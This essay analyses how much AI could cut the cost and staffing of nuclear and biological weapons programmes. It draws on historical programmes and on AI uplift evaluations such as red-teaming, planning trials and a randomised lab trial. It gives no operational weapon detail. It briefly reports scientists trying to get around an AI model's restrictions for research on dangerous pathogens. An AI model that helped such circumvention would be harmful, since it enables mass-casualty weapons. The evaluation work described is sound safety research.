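Kemp drew on the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and on interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technological barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he counted 14 countries that acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. He attributed this to states' abilities having grown while the technology needed for the bomb had not changed.

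The small teams in Kemp's study are a good check on the large historical totals. They show that enrichment no longer needs a workforce of thousands, but not that fifty people can produce a bomb, because a centrifuge team doesn't design or build the weapon. The $20 million covers a plant but leaves out a programme's failed experiments, raw material, security and years of salaries. Several of the countries, including Italy and Sweden, never built weapons, so their teams may also not have had to work in secret.

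The Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1993 that designing a first-generation weapon did not require the high-performance computers of the time. The enormous growth in computing power since 1945 is therefore a poor guide to how much cheaper a first weapon has become.

### Three person-years on paper

In 1964 Livermore Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory in California, began the Nth Country Experiment, named after the unknown next country that might get the bomb. The laboratory asked two physicists with recent PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a "credible nuclear weapon" using only open sources, according to the National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified documents on the project. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

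The physicists could use the laboratory's computers and unclassified technical support. They communicated with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody's reactions could give anything away. The work was meant to take a year but lasted until December 1966, and it used about three person-years. After their last briefing at Livermore, a weapons designer told them that the device would have worked, with a yield of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's.

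Three person-years is a surprisingly small figure, and the minimum may be lower still. Two reviewers at the time pointed out that the physicists had picked the more scientifically interesting of two approaches, while a government might have preferred quick results. On the other hand, all three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and James Frank, who edited the project's report, doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded. The three worked inside a weapons laboratory, and their report mentions possible security leaks there. The project was also a single trial, so it gives no success rate.

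The experiment covered only a small part of the work needed to make a weapon. The physicists didn't build anything, and they assumed their imaginary country had workshops, explosives plants and a supply of fissile material. An appendix to their report estimated that a plant to produce the material would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, including wages for several hundred people. If "several hundred" means 300, running the plant for ten years would take 3,000 person-years, a thousand times as much labour as the design. An AI system that did the whole design unaided would have saved labour equal to a thousandth of that total.

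The physicists thought they had two advantages over wartime Los Alamos, which had far more people and experience. They knew that a bomb could be built, and they had twenty years of published research. If a small team today produced a similar paper design with an AI system, that alone would not show uplift, because a small team did so in the 1960s with a library and the computers of the day.

### Estimates for a minimum programme

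The other way to get a baseline is to add up what a small programme needs, which avoids most of the corrections. *Anatomy of a Project to Produce Nuclear Weapons* (Harney, 2007), a summary of a talk, describes the most systematic version. Harney listed every task needed for one working device and a limited capacity to make more. He then estimated each task's time, labour, materials, equipment and cost, and used standard project-management software to calculate the total cost and duration.

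An analyst can change one task in such a list and see how the total changes, which no historical headcount allows. But each task needs its own estimate, and estimators can leave a task out or assume that work goes to plan. The historical record is a useful check because it includes the mistakes that programmes made.

The simpler estimates for a small open programme are fairly close when converted using consumer prices. Adding ten years' running costs to the cost of the Nth Country plant gives $160 million for the fissile material for five to ten weapons a year. The UN consultants' figure for ten warheads a year was $151 million. Both estimates date from around 1967 and probably used similar information, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

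| Estimate | Output | What it covers | Original figure | 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN consultants, 1967 | 1 warhead a year for 10 years | Material, design, manufacture, testing and storage | $104 million | $1.0 billion |
| UN consultants, 1967 | 10 warheads a year for 10 years | The same | $188 million | $1.8 billion |
| Nth Country appendix, 1967 | 5 to 10 weapons a year for 10 years | Material only | $160 million | $1.5 billion |
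| Office of Technology Assessment, open | 1 bomb a year | Material only | $200 million | $450 million |
| Office of Technology Assessment, clandestine | Larger scale | Material only | $2 billion to $10 billion | $4.5 billion to $22 billion |
| Kemp, 2014 | 1 bomb a year | Enrichment plant only | $20 million | $27 million |

The UN consultants thought that one warhead a year might cost little more than half as much if the country could combine the work with a large power reactor.

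### Programmes that left no record

All these corrections start from documented programmes, which are not a fair sample. South Africa's became known because the government disclosed it, and Iraq's because the country lost a war and had to admit inspectors. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that a large part of the Iraqi programme had escaped detection before then. Without the war, the record might show a much smaller Iraqi programme, or none at all.

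When failed programmes are missing from the historical record, weapons look cheaper than they are. Suppose ten governments each spend $1 billion and four of them get a weapon. If historians later find records of all four successes but only one of the six failures, the success rate appears to be 80 per cent and the cost per success $1.25 billion. The true figures are 40 per cent and $2.5 billion. Small failures are probably the least well recorded, since a team of twenty that gave up after two years leaves few buildings or witnesses. Kemp's interviews may have the same bias, because a programme that soon collapsed is less likely to have had a technical director he could find.

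Missing successes have the opposite effect. A state that built a few weapons cheaply and never told anyone would not appear in the record, and the Office thought others might not easily detect a very small number of deployed weapons. The cheapest success on record may therefore not be the cheapest ever. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

Abandoned programmes should be treated separately, as evidence about the stages they completed. Kemp told MIT News that most of the countries with centrifuges had stopped short of a weapon, apparently satisfied with being able to build one later. Their budgets therefore understate the price of a bomb, and counting the programmes as technical failures would exaggerate how difficult a bomb is to build.

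### A baseline for a programme starting now

The figures above support a rough cost range for a state that has an established industrial base but no AI, and wants one nuclear weapon a year for ten years. Kemp's enrichment plant and the UN consultants' allowances for design, manufacture, testing and storage add up to about $360 million in 2025 dollars. That excludes the plant's running costs, so $400 million is a reasonable lower figure for an open programme. The consultants' own total of $1 billion is a reasonable upper figure. A larger, secret programme would cost between $4.5 billion and $22 billion, and a small secret one probably falls in between.

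Labour is less certain. Adding about 50 people for enrichment to the 100 or so who worked at South Africa's weapons site in the early 1980s gives 150 people, or 1,500 person-years over ten years. The UN consultants quoted an estimate of 1,300 engineers and 500 scientists to build the installations for continuous warhead production. Keeping all of them for ten years would take 18,000 person-years, not counting craftsmen and guards. South Africa took more than eight years from the start of its enrichment plant to its first device, and Iraq would have taken about fourteen if it had reached a small arsenal in the mid-1990s, though more money would shorten either timeline.

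The range for a biological programme is even wider. The Office of Technology Assessment's estimate for a plant to produce a large arsenal is up to about $22 million in today's money. The American wartime programme cost about $1.1 billion in the same terms and had not produced a usable stockpile by the end of the war. Most of the difference comes from research, testing and wartime scale, and no estimate like Harney's shows how much of that cost a new programme could avoid.

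Even a wide range is enough to reveal the most common error, which is comparing an AI-assisted programme today with a historical one. Suppose a nuclear programme would need 10,000 person-years today without AI and 9,000 with it. AI would then save 10 per cent of the labour. An analyst who compares the 9,000 with the Manhattan Project's 180,000 would conclude that AI saves 95 per cent. Of the 171,000 person-years between those two figures, 170,000 come from a smaller arsenal, a slower schedule, fewer parallel routes, decades of published research and better machines.

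Using a baseline from the 1960s instead of 1945 would remove only part of the error. The open literature of 1964 was already good enough for three physicists to design a weapon, but the manufacturing tools that Kemp describes kept improving for another fifty years.

Whether a programme needs 1,500 person-years or 18,000 matters more for judging which states could complete one than for estimating the percentage AI would save. If AI cut the work by 10 per cent, a state that could spare 1,400 person-years would need AI to succeed, and could succeed with it, only if the programme required between 1,400 and about 1,550 person-years without AI. If the programme required 10,000, the state would still need 9,000 with AI.

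## Why well-funded programmes failed

AI can make a weapons programme smaller only by supplying something the programme lacks. The binding constraint is the input whose shortage holds a programme back, and adding other inputs does not help until that shortage ends. Suppose a laboratory can run ten experiments a month and its scientists already propose twenty. If an AI system raises the number of proposals to forty, the laboratory still runs ten experiments, though they may be better ones.

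Past programmes could have been short of written knowledge, tacit knowledge (skill that people learn through practice and from colleagues), organisation, or materials and equipment. Dennis's article in a CIA journal, *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists what a state needs to build nuclear weapons, from fissile material and chemists to institutions that can manage a large construction project, but it doesn't show which of these ran short. Programmes that had plenty of one resource and still failed provide better evidence.

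### Documents and equipment

The Nth Country Experiment suggests that after the 1960s, few states with trained physicists lacked the written knowledge to design a simple nuclear weapon. An AI system that finds and explains published work would therefore give such a state little that it couldn't get from a library. Written knowledge may still be scarce for a group without scientists, or when a weapon is so new that nobody has published much about it.

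Libya bought enrichment equipment and weapon-design papers from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but it still had no working enrichment plant when it renounced its nuclear weapons programme in December 2003. Staffing was part of the problem, according to Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons*. Some staff stayed away because of the commute, others took second jobs because their pay was so low, and laboratories stood empty when the programme was supposed to be expanding.

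An AI system might have done some of the missing staff's calculations, but Libya would still have needed people on site to install the equipment and get it running. The case is imperfect evidence because Libya gave up the programme in a political settlement and might have succeeded with more time, though it had already owned the equipment for several years without succeeding.

Other programmes did run short of material. South Africa's later weapons, by Stumpf's account, had to wait for its enrichment plant.

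### Skill that is hard to write down

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, used the history of how nuclear weapons spread and designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to developing them. They concluded that if design work stopped and the designers retired without successors, a later programme would partly have to reinvent the weapon instead of copying it. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the ways a state could make disarmament hard to reverse.

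MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that the Los Alamos physicists had expected producing uranium and plutonium to be the hard part. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated. (Wellerstein puts the number of staff lower, at a couple of thousand at most.) The physicists were right that making the material would take most of the money, but wrong about how much skilled work would remain afterwards.

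The Nth Country Experiment is weak evidence against the tacit knowledge argument. Its physicists had no weapons experience, but they only had to produce a design on paper, and engineering skill matters most when people try to build a weapon and make it reliable. South Africa's engineers spent several years refining and retesting a device that already existed. Their case suggests that a shortage of tacit knowledge usually delays a state rather than stopping it permanently, because people can acquire the skill by practising.

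How much time tacit knowledge adds to a programme is disputed, and the people best placed to judge often have a stake in the answer. *Nuclear Weapons Experts* (Spinardi, 1998) notes that the content and importance of tacit knowledge are open to debate, and that disagreements about it parallel social interests. For example, a weapons laboratory defending its budget has reason to stress skills that only its staff have.

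Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". If a skill simply hasn't been written down, someone still could write it down and an AI system could then pass it on, but each new worker has to learn at the bench any skill that can't be put into words. A system trained mainly on text starts with much the same gaps as the text, although it may be able to infer some of what the writers left out.

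### Secrecy in biological programmes

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) extends the argument to biology. She argues that the Soviet and Iraqi programmes achieved less than their funding and equipment should have allowed because skill belongs to teams as well as individuals and is hard to transfer. A programme has to keep its teams together and let them learn from one another, but secrecy and authoritarian management make this harder. When Soviet officials moved production of a weapon to a new plant, they had to send experienced staff as well as the documents.

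In *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (2025), Smithson shows how secrecy worked inside the Soviet institutes. She visited 16 of the facilities and interviewed more than 100 of the scientists. Managers told new recruits not to talk to colleagues in neighbouring laboratories. The recruits found this odd, since scientists normally learn a great deal from such conversations. There were four levels of access, and few people knew everything that happened even in their own institute.

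The Soviet programme seems to have been well funded. In 1987, according to Smithson, Gorbachev approved a billion-dollar five-year plan, and the programme recruited from the best universities. Politics had earlier done more damage than any lack of money. Stalin's purges killed many of the first military researchers, and the state's support for Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, set back the Soviet life sciences for decades.

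Secrecy and political damage did not stop the Soviet Union from building an arsenal, but they probably made the programme use more people and time than it needed. Nobody has measured how many of its roughly 60,000 staff a better-organised programme would not have needed.

An AI system could in principle reduce how much secrecy hinders research. If it ran on a programme's own computers and had access to every laboratory's records, it could answer one team's question with another team's results. But it would also give users access to the secrets that separating the teams was meant to protect. The security service would have to allow that, and it would still have the same reasons for keeping the teams apart.

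### Political interference or neglect

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans asks why at least half of the nuclear weapons projects launched since 1970 have definitively failed, and why the successful ones have generally taken far longer than expected, even though nuclear technology and knowledge have spread. All seven countries that started before 1970 succeeded fairly quickly, and ten have started since, according to an essay by Hymans quoted in *Iran Nukes*, a post on the blog Outside the Beltway.

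Five of the seventeen projects failed, all of them among the later ten. If early and late projects had the same chance of success, five failures would all fall among the later ten only about 4 per cent of the time. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the numbers don't show the cause.

Hymans blames these failures on the way rulers treat their scientists and engineers. In The Diplomat (2012), he said that most early projects belonged to states whose bureaucracies followed rules and encouraged professional work, while most later ones belonged to "neo-patrimonial" states, where politics and personal rule intrude on technical work and stifle professionalism. He named Libya and Iraq as clear examples of the latter. ISSF's *Roundtable 6-3*, a scholarly discussion of his book, draws the distinction slightly differently, arguing that neo-patrimonial states, unlike rule-based ones, can't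 cope with a meddling leader.

China is Hymans's example of good management. As the Carnegie Endowment (2013) summarises the case, Mao Zedong gave the bomb high priority, a gifted organiser, Nie Rongzhen, had the freedom to run the project, and it succeeded after about half a decade. Yugoslavia's nuclear programme was poorly organised and lost scientists to the West. When Josip Broz Tito ordered his generals to build a bomb after India's 1974 test, they did not produce one. The comparison is suggestive, but China was also much larger and had received Soviet help in the 1950s.

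The comparison between early and late projects has the same problem. The early countries included the strongest industrial powers, and export controls became stricter after 1970, so management was not the only difference between the two groups. Hymans replies that later projects often found ways around the controls. Doing so can still take years, though, and the delay would look like inefficiency.

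Good Authority's account also disputes Hymans's claim that the scientists needed less interference. In Libya and Iraq, leaders did not micromanage the nuclear programmes or even monitor them closely. The heads of Iraq's programme reported selectively to Saddam Hussein and concealed major failures and delays without getting caught, which fits Khadduri's description of a progress report to Saddam as full of exaggeration. On this view, the scientists needed more supervision.

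The two accounts suggest different ways AI might help. If the problem is that rulers demoralise their experts, software could reduce the number of experts a programme needs. If the problem is that managers hide failures, an AI system could review progress, but this would help only if staff didn't give it the same false reports they give the ruler.

Hymans also criticises what he calls "proliferation determinism", the belief that getting the bomb is no longer very difficult. But Kemp's evidence on centrifuges suggests that small teams in many countries mastered enrichment with few resources. The two findings can be reconciled because Kemp counted countries that acquired centrifuges, including well-run ones such as Sweden, while Hymans counted attempts to build a weapon, many of them in badly run states. A few dozen competent people may be enough for enrichment if their government lets them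 work properly, while even a few thousand may not be enough under a government that doesn't.

### Aum Shinrikyo and Islamic State

The Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and members with science degrees. The most detailed account of its weapons work is a study led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary. According to Sørensen's summary of the study in *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks*, Aum attempted at least six biological attacks between 1990 and 1995, and all failed. The group then turned to chemical weapons, and its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people.

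Aum failed for three reasons. Its members had degrees but lacked practical skill. Danzig's study found that the group's strict hierarchy made the work easy to start and fund but distorted judgements about how it was going. Fear of the police also repeatedly interrupted the programme, and members destroyed material and equipment because they expected a raid. Sørensen thinks information was never the main obstacle.

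Islamic State had more people. At its peak, according to Sørensen, it employed hundreds in its chemical and biological work and spent more than $10 million a year. It carried out dozens of chemical attacks but never had a usable biological weapon. It tried to recruit scientists and technicians from the United States, Britain, France and Belgium, so it evidently thought it needed more skilled people.

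Those figures are close to the 200 staff and $10 million a year usually quoted for South Africa's Project Coast. But Project Coast was a state programme. It had front companies and the support of an army medical service, and it had no reason to fear the police. Islamic State was fighting a war on its own territory. Organisations of similar size and budget can therefore face very different obstacles.

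The two groups are a poor guide to what a state would find difficult. A state that lacks practical skill can train people for years or hire them abroad, whereas Aum had only a few years before the police intervened. An AI system that shortened the learning period might therefore determine whether a group like Aum succeeded, but only save time for a state.

### Whether money can now buy the skill

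The evidence for tacit knowledge comes mostly from twentieth-century programmes. Researchers disagree about whether biology has since become "deskilled", meaning that people with less training can now do work that once needed an expert.

There are three arguments that the need for expert skill has fallen. Written procedures and ready-made kits have turned some of what experts knew into instructions. Companies sell laboratory work as a service, so the customer buys the result without having to learn the skill. Machines also carry out more of the steps. The journal call for papers *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biosecurity* adds that language models lower the barriers to applying advanced biology and that cloud laboratories, which do experiments to order, need little human involvement.

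The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, thinks AI can substitute for tacit knowledge that once took decades to acquire. It says the need for laboratories, trained staff and experimental testing is still an obstacle, but a weakening one. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) likewise argues that AI shortens work that used to require years of expertise and costly laboratories.

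Part of this argument rests on a real difference between an AI system and a manual. A manual's author can't know what will go wrong for a particular reader, but a user can tell an AI system what has just happened, try what it suggests and report the result, much as a trainee would with an experienced colleague. The AI system still depends on what the user notices and mentions, whereas a colleague in the room might spot a mistake the trainee missed. Only laboratory trials can show how much of the colleague's role an AI system can fill.

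Sceptics point out that kits and services shift skilled work to the supplier but don't remove the need for it. The company selling a service still employs experts, and customers depend on its willingness to sell. In 2018 a team at the University of Alberta published its reconstruction of an extinct horse virus using commercially made DNA, at a reported cost of about $100,000. The work shows that money can buy a step that scientists once had to do themselves. But an experienced virologist led the team, so the work is weak evidence of what untrained people could do with the same money.

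*AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) reports that AI systems that write and run code have opened computational biology to a much wider group of researchers. On a computer, an AI system can run a program, see the error and correct it. In the laboratory, it can work this way only if a person or a robot carries out each step. AI could therefore reduce the skill needed for a programme's analysis while leaving its laboratory work much as it was.

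According to Enikos' *New York Times*, a Greek summary of a New York Times article, the Stanford biologist Drew Endy told the newspaper in September 2026 that chatbots had so far had a relatively limited net effect on biosecurity risk, but he thought models built specifically for biology could change that. *Biotechnology and artificial intelligence* (2026), by TAB, the German parliament's technology assessment office, concludes that nobody can reliably assess how the risk will develop.

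### Why trained people may gain more than novices

TAB also notes that the debate has focused on people without specialist knowledge. Denmark's 2026 assessment of man-made biological threats, *Det biologiske trusselsbillede 2026*, gives equal attention to people who have it. The Centre for Biosecurity and Biopreparedness, the country's biosecurity authority, published the assessment in June. An older edition (Center for Biosikring og Bioberedskab, 2016) already had a chapter on whether technology offered a shortcut to new biological weapons.

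According to Sørensen's account of the 2026 assessment, the Danish centre thinks AI gives people without a professional background only a limited advantage, but gives competent actors a significant one, especially in developing new weapons. One reason is that chatbots make things up, and trained people know enough to catch the errors. They can also use AI built into specialised research tools. The centre expects it to be some time before chatbots are of much use to anyone without training and hands-on experience.

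Sørensen adds that Aum was limited by its lack of practical skill and organisation, so better information would not have helped it much. A team that already has a laboratory and skilled staff faces a different limit, such as the number of designs it can examine, and AI can help with that. On this argument, how much AI helps a programme depends on what the programme already has.

The Danish assessment cites two studies, and neither tests this claim directly. In a 2023 study, MIT students spent an hour asking a chatbot for dangerous information and obtained some. In a 2024 RAND study, teams playing attackers wrote plans that were no more viable with a language model than without one. Both studies covered information and planning, not laboratory work, and used models that are now old. The centre's view of competent actors is therefore an expert judgement, although others share it. According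 to Enikos' *MI5*, a Greek summary of an October 2026 analysis in The Guardian, Filippa Lentzos of King's College London considers established programmes the most serious concern today because AI amplifies existing expertise.

The Danish view is compatible with the suggestion in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that states may gain less from AI in relative terms but more in absolute ones. Suppose AI raises a novice group's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent and a trained team's from 20 to 30 per cent. The novices become five times as likely to succeed but will still almost certainly fail. The trained team becomes only one and a half times as likely to succeed, but its chance rises by ten percentage points.

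Trained scientists have tried to get this kind of help. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that scientists in unnamed countries had tried, in five cases, to use Claude for research that may have involved dangerous viruses or toxins, and that some had looked for ways around its restrictions. The cases don't show whether the scientists worked for weapons programmes or how much they would have gained, but they do show that a secret programme risks detection when it uses a company's model. It could avoid this risk by running a model on its own computers, but it might have to settle for a weaker one.

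### What would count as relieving a constraint

Anthropic treats rare expert talent as the limiting factor in developing novel weapons, and past programmes support this only in part. Lysenko's influence left the Soviet Union short of geneticists. Aum, however, lacked ordinary practical skill, and Libya had trouble getting staff to come to work. Competent people are much more common than the world-leading specialists in Anthropic's threshold, who might number in the hundreds. The Danish centre estimates that up to 30,000 people worldwide have doctorates in virology that qualify them for advanced work with viruses.

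A model could therefore remove the shortage holding a particular programme back without being able to replace a leading specialist. Even a model that could replace the specialist might make no difference if the programme was held up by the lack of a plant. Sørensen also suggests that a model might one day do the work of much of a team, leaving fewer people for the police to find. The Danish centre thinks current models are nowhere near that.

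| Constraint | What would count as AI relieving it | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| Written knowledge | People with the AI system produce a sound plan that similar people with a library and a search engine can't, or produce it much sooner | The system correctly repeats published information |
| Tacit knowledge | Beginners using the system complete a harmless procedure of equal difficulty as often as beginners with an experienced colleague | The system scores well on a written test or describes the procedure correctly |
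| Organisation: management | The same staff finish a whole project sooner because managers find failures earlier and act on them | The system writes plans and progress reports that managers ignore or staff falsify |
| Organisation: secrecy and police pressure | Fewer people need to take part for the same result, and no outside company sees the requests | Each person saves time, but the programme needs just as many people |
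| Materials and equipment | A working plant produces more, or a team builds one sooner or with less equipment | Designers finish sooner and then wait for material |

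## Measuring how much AI changes the work

To know for certain whether AI relieves any of these constraints, researchers would have to run the same weapons programme with and without it. They cannot do that, so they test models and people on parts of the work or on harmless substitutes. The table lists their methods from least to most like a real programme.

| Method | What researchers hold fixed | What they measure | What it can show about resources |
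|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge benchmark | The questions | Share of correct answers | Almost nothing, since there is no project to staff |
| Agent task | The task, tools and computing budget | Quality of the model's finished work | Labour saved on that task, if people have done it under similar conditions |
| Expert red-teaming | The experts and the days they spend | Experts' ratings of the help they got | Which specialists a team might do without, in the experts' opinion |
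| Planning trial | The people, task and deadline | Quality of written plans | Help with planning, but not with carrying out the plan |
| Laboratory trial | The people, equipment and deadline | How many people finish, and how soon | Time saved on bench work |
| Data from legitimate research | Very little | What an organisation actually produces | The effect on a whole organisation, mixed with every other change |

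### Testing the model alone

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models. On one benchmark, a multiple-choice virology test with images, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 in results Anthropic published in September 2026, while human experts averaged 0.22. Those experts can do laboratory work that the model can't, so the test must leave out much of what makes an expert useful to a programme. Claude Opus 4.6 had already scored 0.48 in February, more than twice the experts' average. The rise since then doesn't measure how many people a programme needs.

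Agent tasks give a model tools and let it work through many steps. Anthropic uses two long virology tasks and treats a score above 0.80 as notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on the first task, less than the older Opus 4.7, and Anthropic traced the decline to shorter answers that skipped small steps that earned credit. A model can therefore score below 0.80 because it writes less. Anthropic also plans to stop using an automated test of DNA design because it increasingly doubts that the scores show whether the designs would work.

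The most informative of these tests for resources is one that people have also taken. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, had given a sequence-design problem to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology, and told them to spend no more than two or three hours on it. Mythos 5.1 had two hours of computer use and a limit of one million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. It beat the 90th percentile of the human scores on the prediction half of the problem and the 75th on the design half. A programme with this model could probably save a few hours of a very good specialist's time on each problem of this kind. The test does not measure how often a programme would meet such problems, and Anthropic describes it as an early indicator that is not sufficient by itself.

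A run limited to a million tokens may understate what a determined user could get from the model. A weapons programme would have no reason to stop there, and Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure when Anthropic allowed it 24 hours, two million tokens and a look at eight earlier attempts. The extra computing or the earlier attempts might explain the improvement, since Anthropic changed both at once. But the run that beat the best human on prediction was one of eight, and a real team would need some way to recognise its best run, which might mean testing several designs in the laboratory.

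### What experts say about the help they get

In red-teaming, experts act as attackers and test how much the model helps them. Anthropic's February report on Claude Opus 4.6 describes two days of red-teaming with specialists in bioengineering and biosecurity. The specialists generally called the model a "force multiplier" for the speed and breadth of research, especially for summarising literature and producing many ideas. They also found that it was overconfident, invented citations, tended to agree with the user and was bad at telling valuable ideas from implausible ones.

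Experts praised later models more but had similar complaints. In June, several told Anthropic that Mythos 5 had done work they would otherwise have asked a specialist consultant to do. They also had to push it repeatedly to withdraw optimistic plans, and it tended to propose complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work.

Experts score an AI model's help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, more than twelve experts gave that model a median score of 2. The biologists who tested Mythos 5.1 also gave it a median of 2, and none of them gave it a 4.

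These scores can't be converted into an amount of labour saved. A score of 2 means, among other things, that the model "saves expert meaningful time", and an expert who saved one hour a week and one who saved twenty could both reasonably give it. The top two scores depend on the quality of the advice, so a model that halved every expert's workload without telling them anything new might still score 2. If the median score is the same from one model to the next, that is therefore weak evidence that the labour saving hasn't grown.

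The small number of experts also makes the ratings less reliable. Anthropic reports ratings of Mythos 5.1 from three chemistry experts. Two gave it a 3, meaning comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the other gave it a 0. The median is 3 and the mean is 2, and replacing one chemist could change either. With so few raters, nobody can tell whether the 0 came from the model, the problem that expert chose or how the expert used the model.

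Anthropic relies on these opinions because its models do so well on the automated tests that the tests no longer distinguish between them. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, argues that the evaluations for novel weapons have turned from formal tests into "largely vibe checks" for this reason. That description is fair, but a good expert's judgement may still be better evidence than a precise score on such a test.

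Experts noted that Mythos 5.1 produced plans that ignored stated limits on laboratory space and staff. A team that followed such a plan would need more people than it had, and a team that noticed the problem would have to spend time cutting the plan down. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. In chemistry, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more capable when its users had more expertise. This fits the Danish biosecurity centre's view that trained people gain more than novices, though it comes from experts' impressions rather than a trial that compared the two groups.

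### Planning trials with people

In the planning trial behind Anthropic's 2.8-fold cut-off, novices had two days to draft a plan, which the consultancy Deloitte then marked. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, those with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42 per cent, and those with only the internet scored 25 per cent.

Anthropic gives the 63 per cent a margin of 13 points either way, so the true score could be anywhere from 50 to 76 per cent. Even if the comparison group's 25 per cent was exactly right, the model group's score could be anywhere from 2.0 to 3.0 times as high. The cut-off lies inside this range, so the trial could not show which side of it the model was on. All the participants with Opus 4 also made errors that Deloitte classed as critical failures, so a plan that scored 63 per cent might still not work.

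In another trial, people with PhD-level expertise wrote a step-by-step protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Protocols written with Opus 4.6 contained an average of 5.6 critical failures, well above the 1.8 that Anthropic treated as enough to rule out the more serious capability. A virology protocol trial with Mythos Preview, published two months later, found an average of 4.3 (*Section 2*).

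A drop from an average of 5.6 critical failures to 4.3 is hard to convert into staff or time saved. If a single critical failure is enough to make a plan fail, reducing the number from six to four makes no difference. But a programme with laboratories would test its plan and repair the failures it found, so each failure that AI prevented would save the time needed to repair it, which might be an afternoon or a year. Anthropic's February table also gives no average for experts without the model, so the 5.6 indicates how good the plans were but not how much the model improved them.

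In June Anthropic reported a chemical trial in which seven chemists with PhDs had Mythos 5 and three had only the internet. The trial found significant uplift, but with only three people in the comparison group, one unusually weak chemist could account for much of the difference. Anthropic also had five teams write plans for biological scenarios. Each team had a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with the least in acquisition and production, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan.

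### Sixteen hours or seventy-two days

The closest result to a measure of resources comes from a harmless exercise in the same June system card. Anthropic paired each of six biologists with an expert in using language models and gave each pair 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an invented plant disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, including two of the world's leading experts, and three were general microbiologists. Independent experts marked the plans and estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5.

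Two people working for 16 hours supply 32 hours of labour, or four eight-hour days. If the graders meant one person's working days, each team used about an eighteenth of the labour they estimated. If they meant days for a team of two, it used about a thirty-sixth. Either saving would be very large, but every team had the model, so the comparison depends on the graders' estimate of how long the work would have taken without it. Graders may overestimate the labour behind a document when a model has written much of it. A specialist working alone might have produced ten good pages where the model produced fifty, and a programme might need only the ten.

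The plans were also never tried. Planning is one stage of a project, and a team that plans in two days may still need two years in the laboratory and the field.

Anthropic saw the exercise as its strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might replace scarce specialists, because two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. With so few teams, this could easily be luck, since generalists would take the top two places one time in five even if all six teams were equally good. In September Anthropic repeated the exercise using Mythos 5.1, with two specialist teams and three generalist teams, and the specialists did slightly better. The graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists.

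The two exercises suggest that a generalist with the model can write a plan about as good as a specialist's with the model. They don't show that the model removed the specialists' advantage, because nobody measured that advantage without it. Specialists might have had little advantage in a 16-hour exercise anyway, perhaps because their knowledge matters more when an experiment goes wrong. Two more groups, one of generalists and one of specialists, both working without the model, would have shown how large the advantage was.

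### A randomised trial in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on practical work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a working laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Each participant worked alone on five tasks that together represented a virology workflow. Staff taught them safety but no technique, and did not tell them which materials to use.

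Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial began, and the people judging the samples did not know who had used AI. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers set up, was one of the funders and had a representative on the advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

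The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is consistent with AI either cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

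There were some signs that AI helped with individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, and the difference was significant. Hong and colleagues also divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

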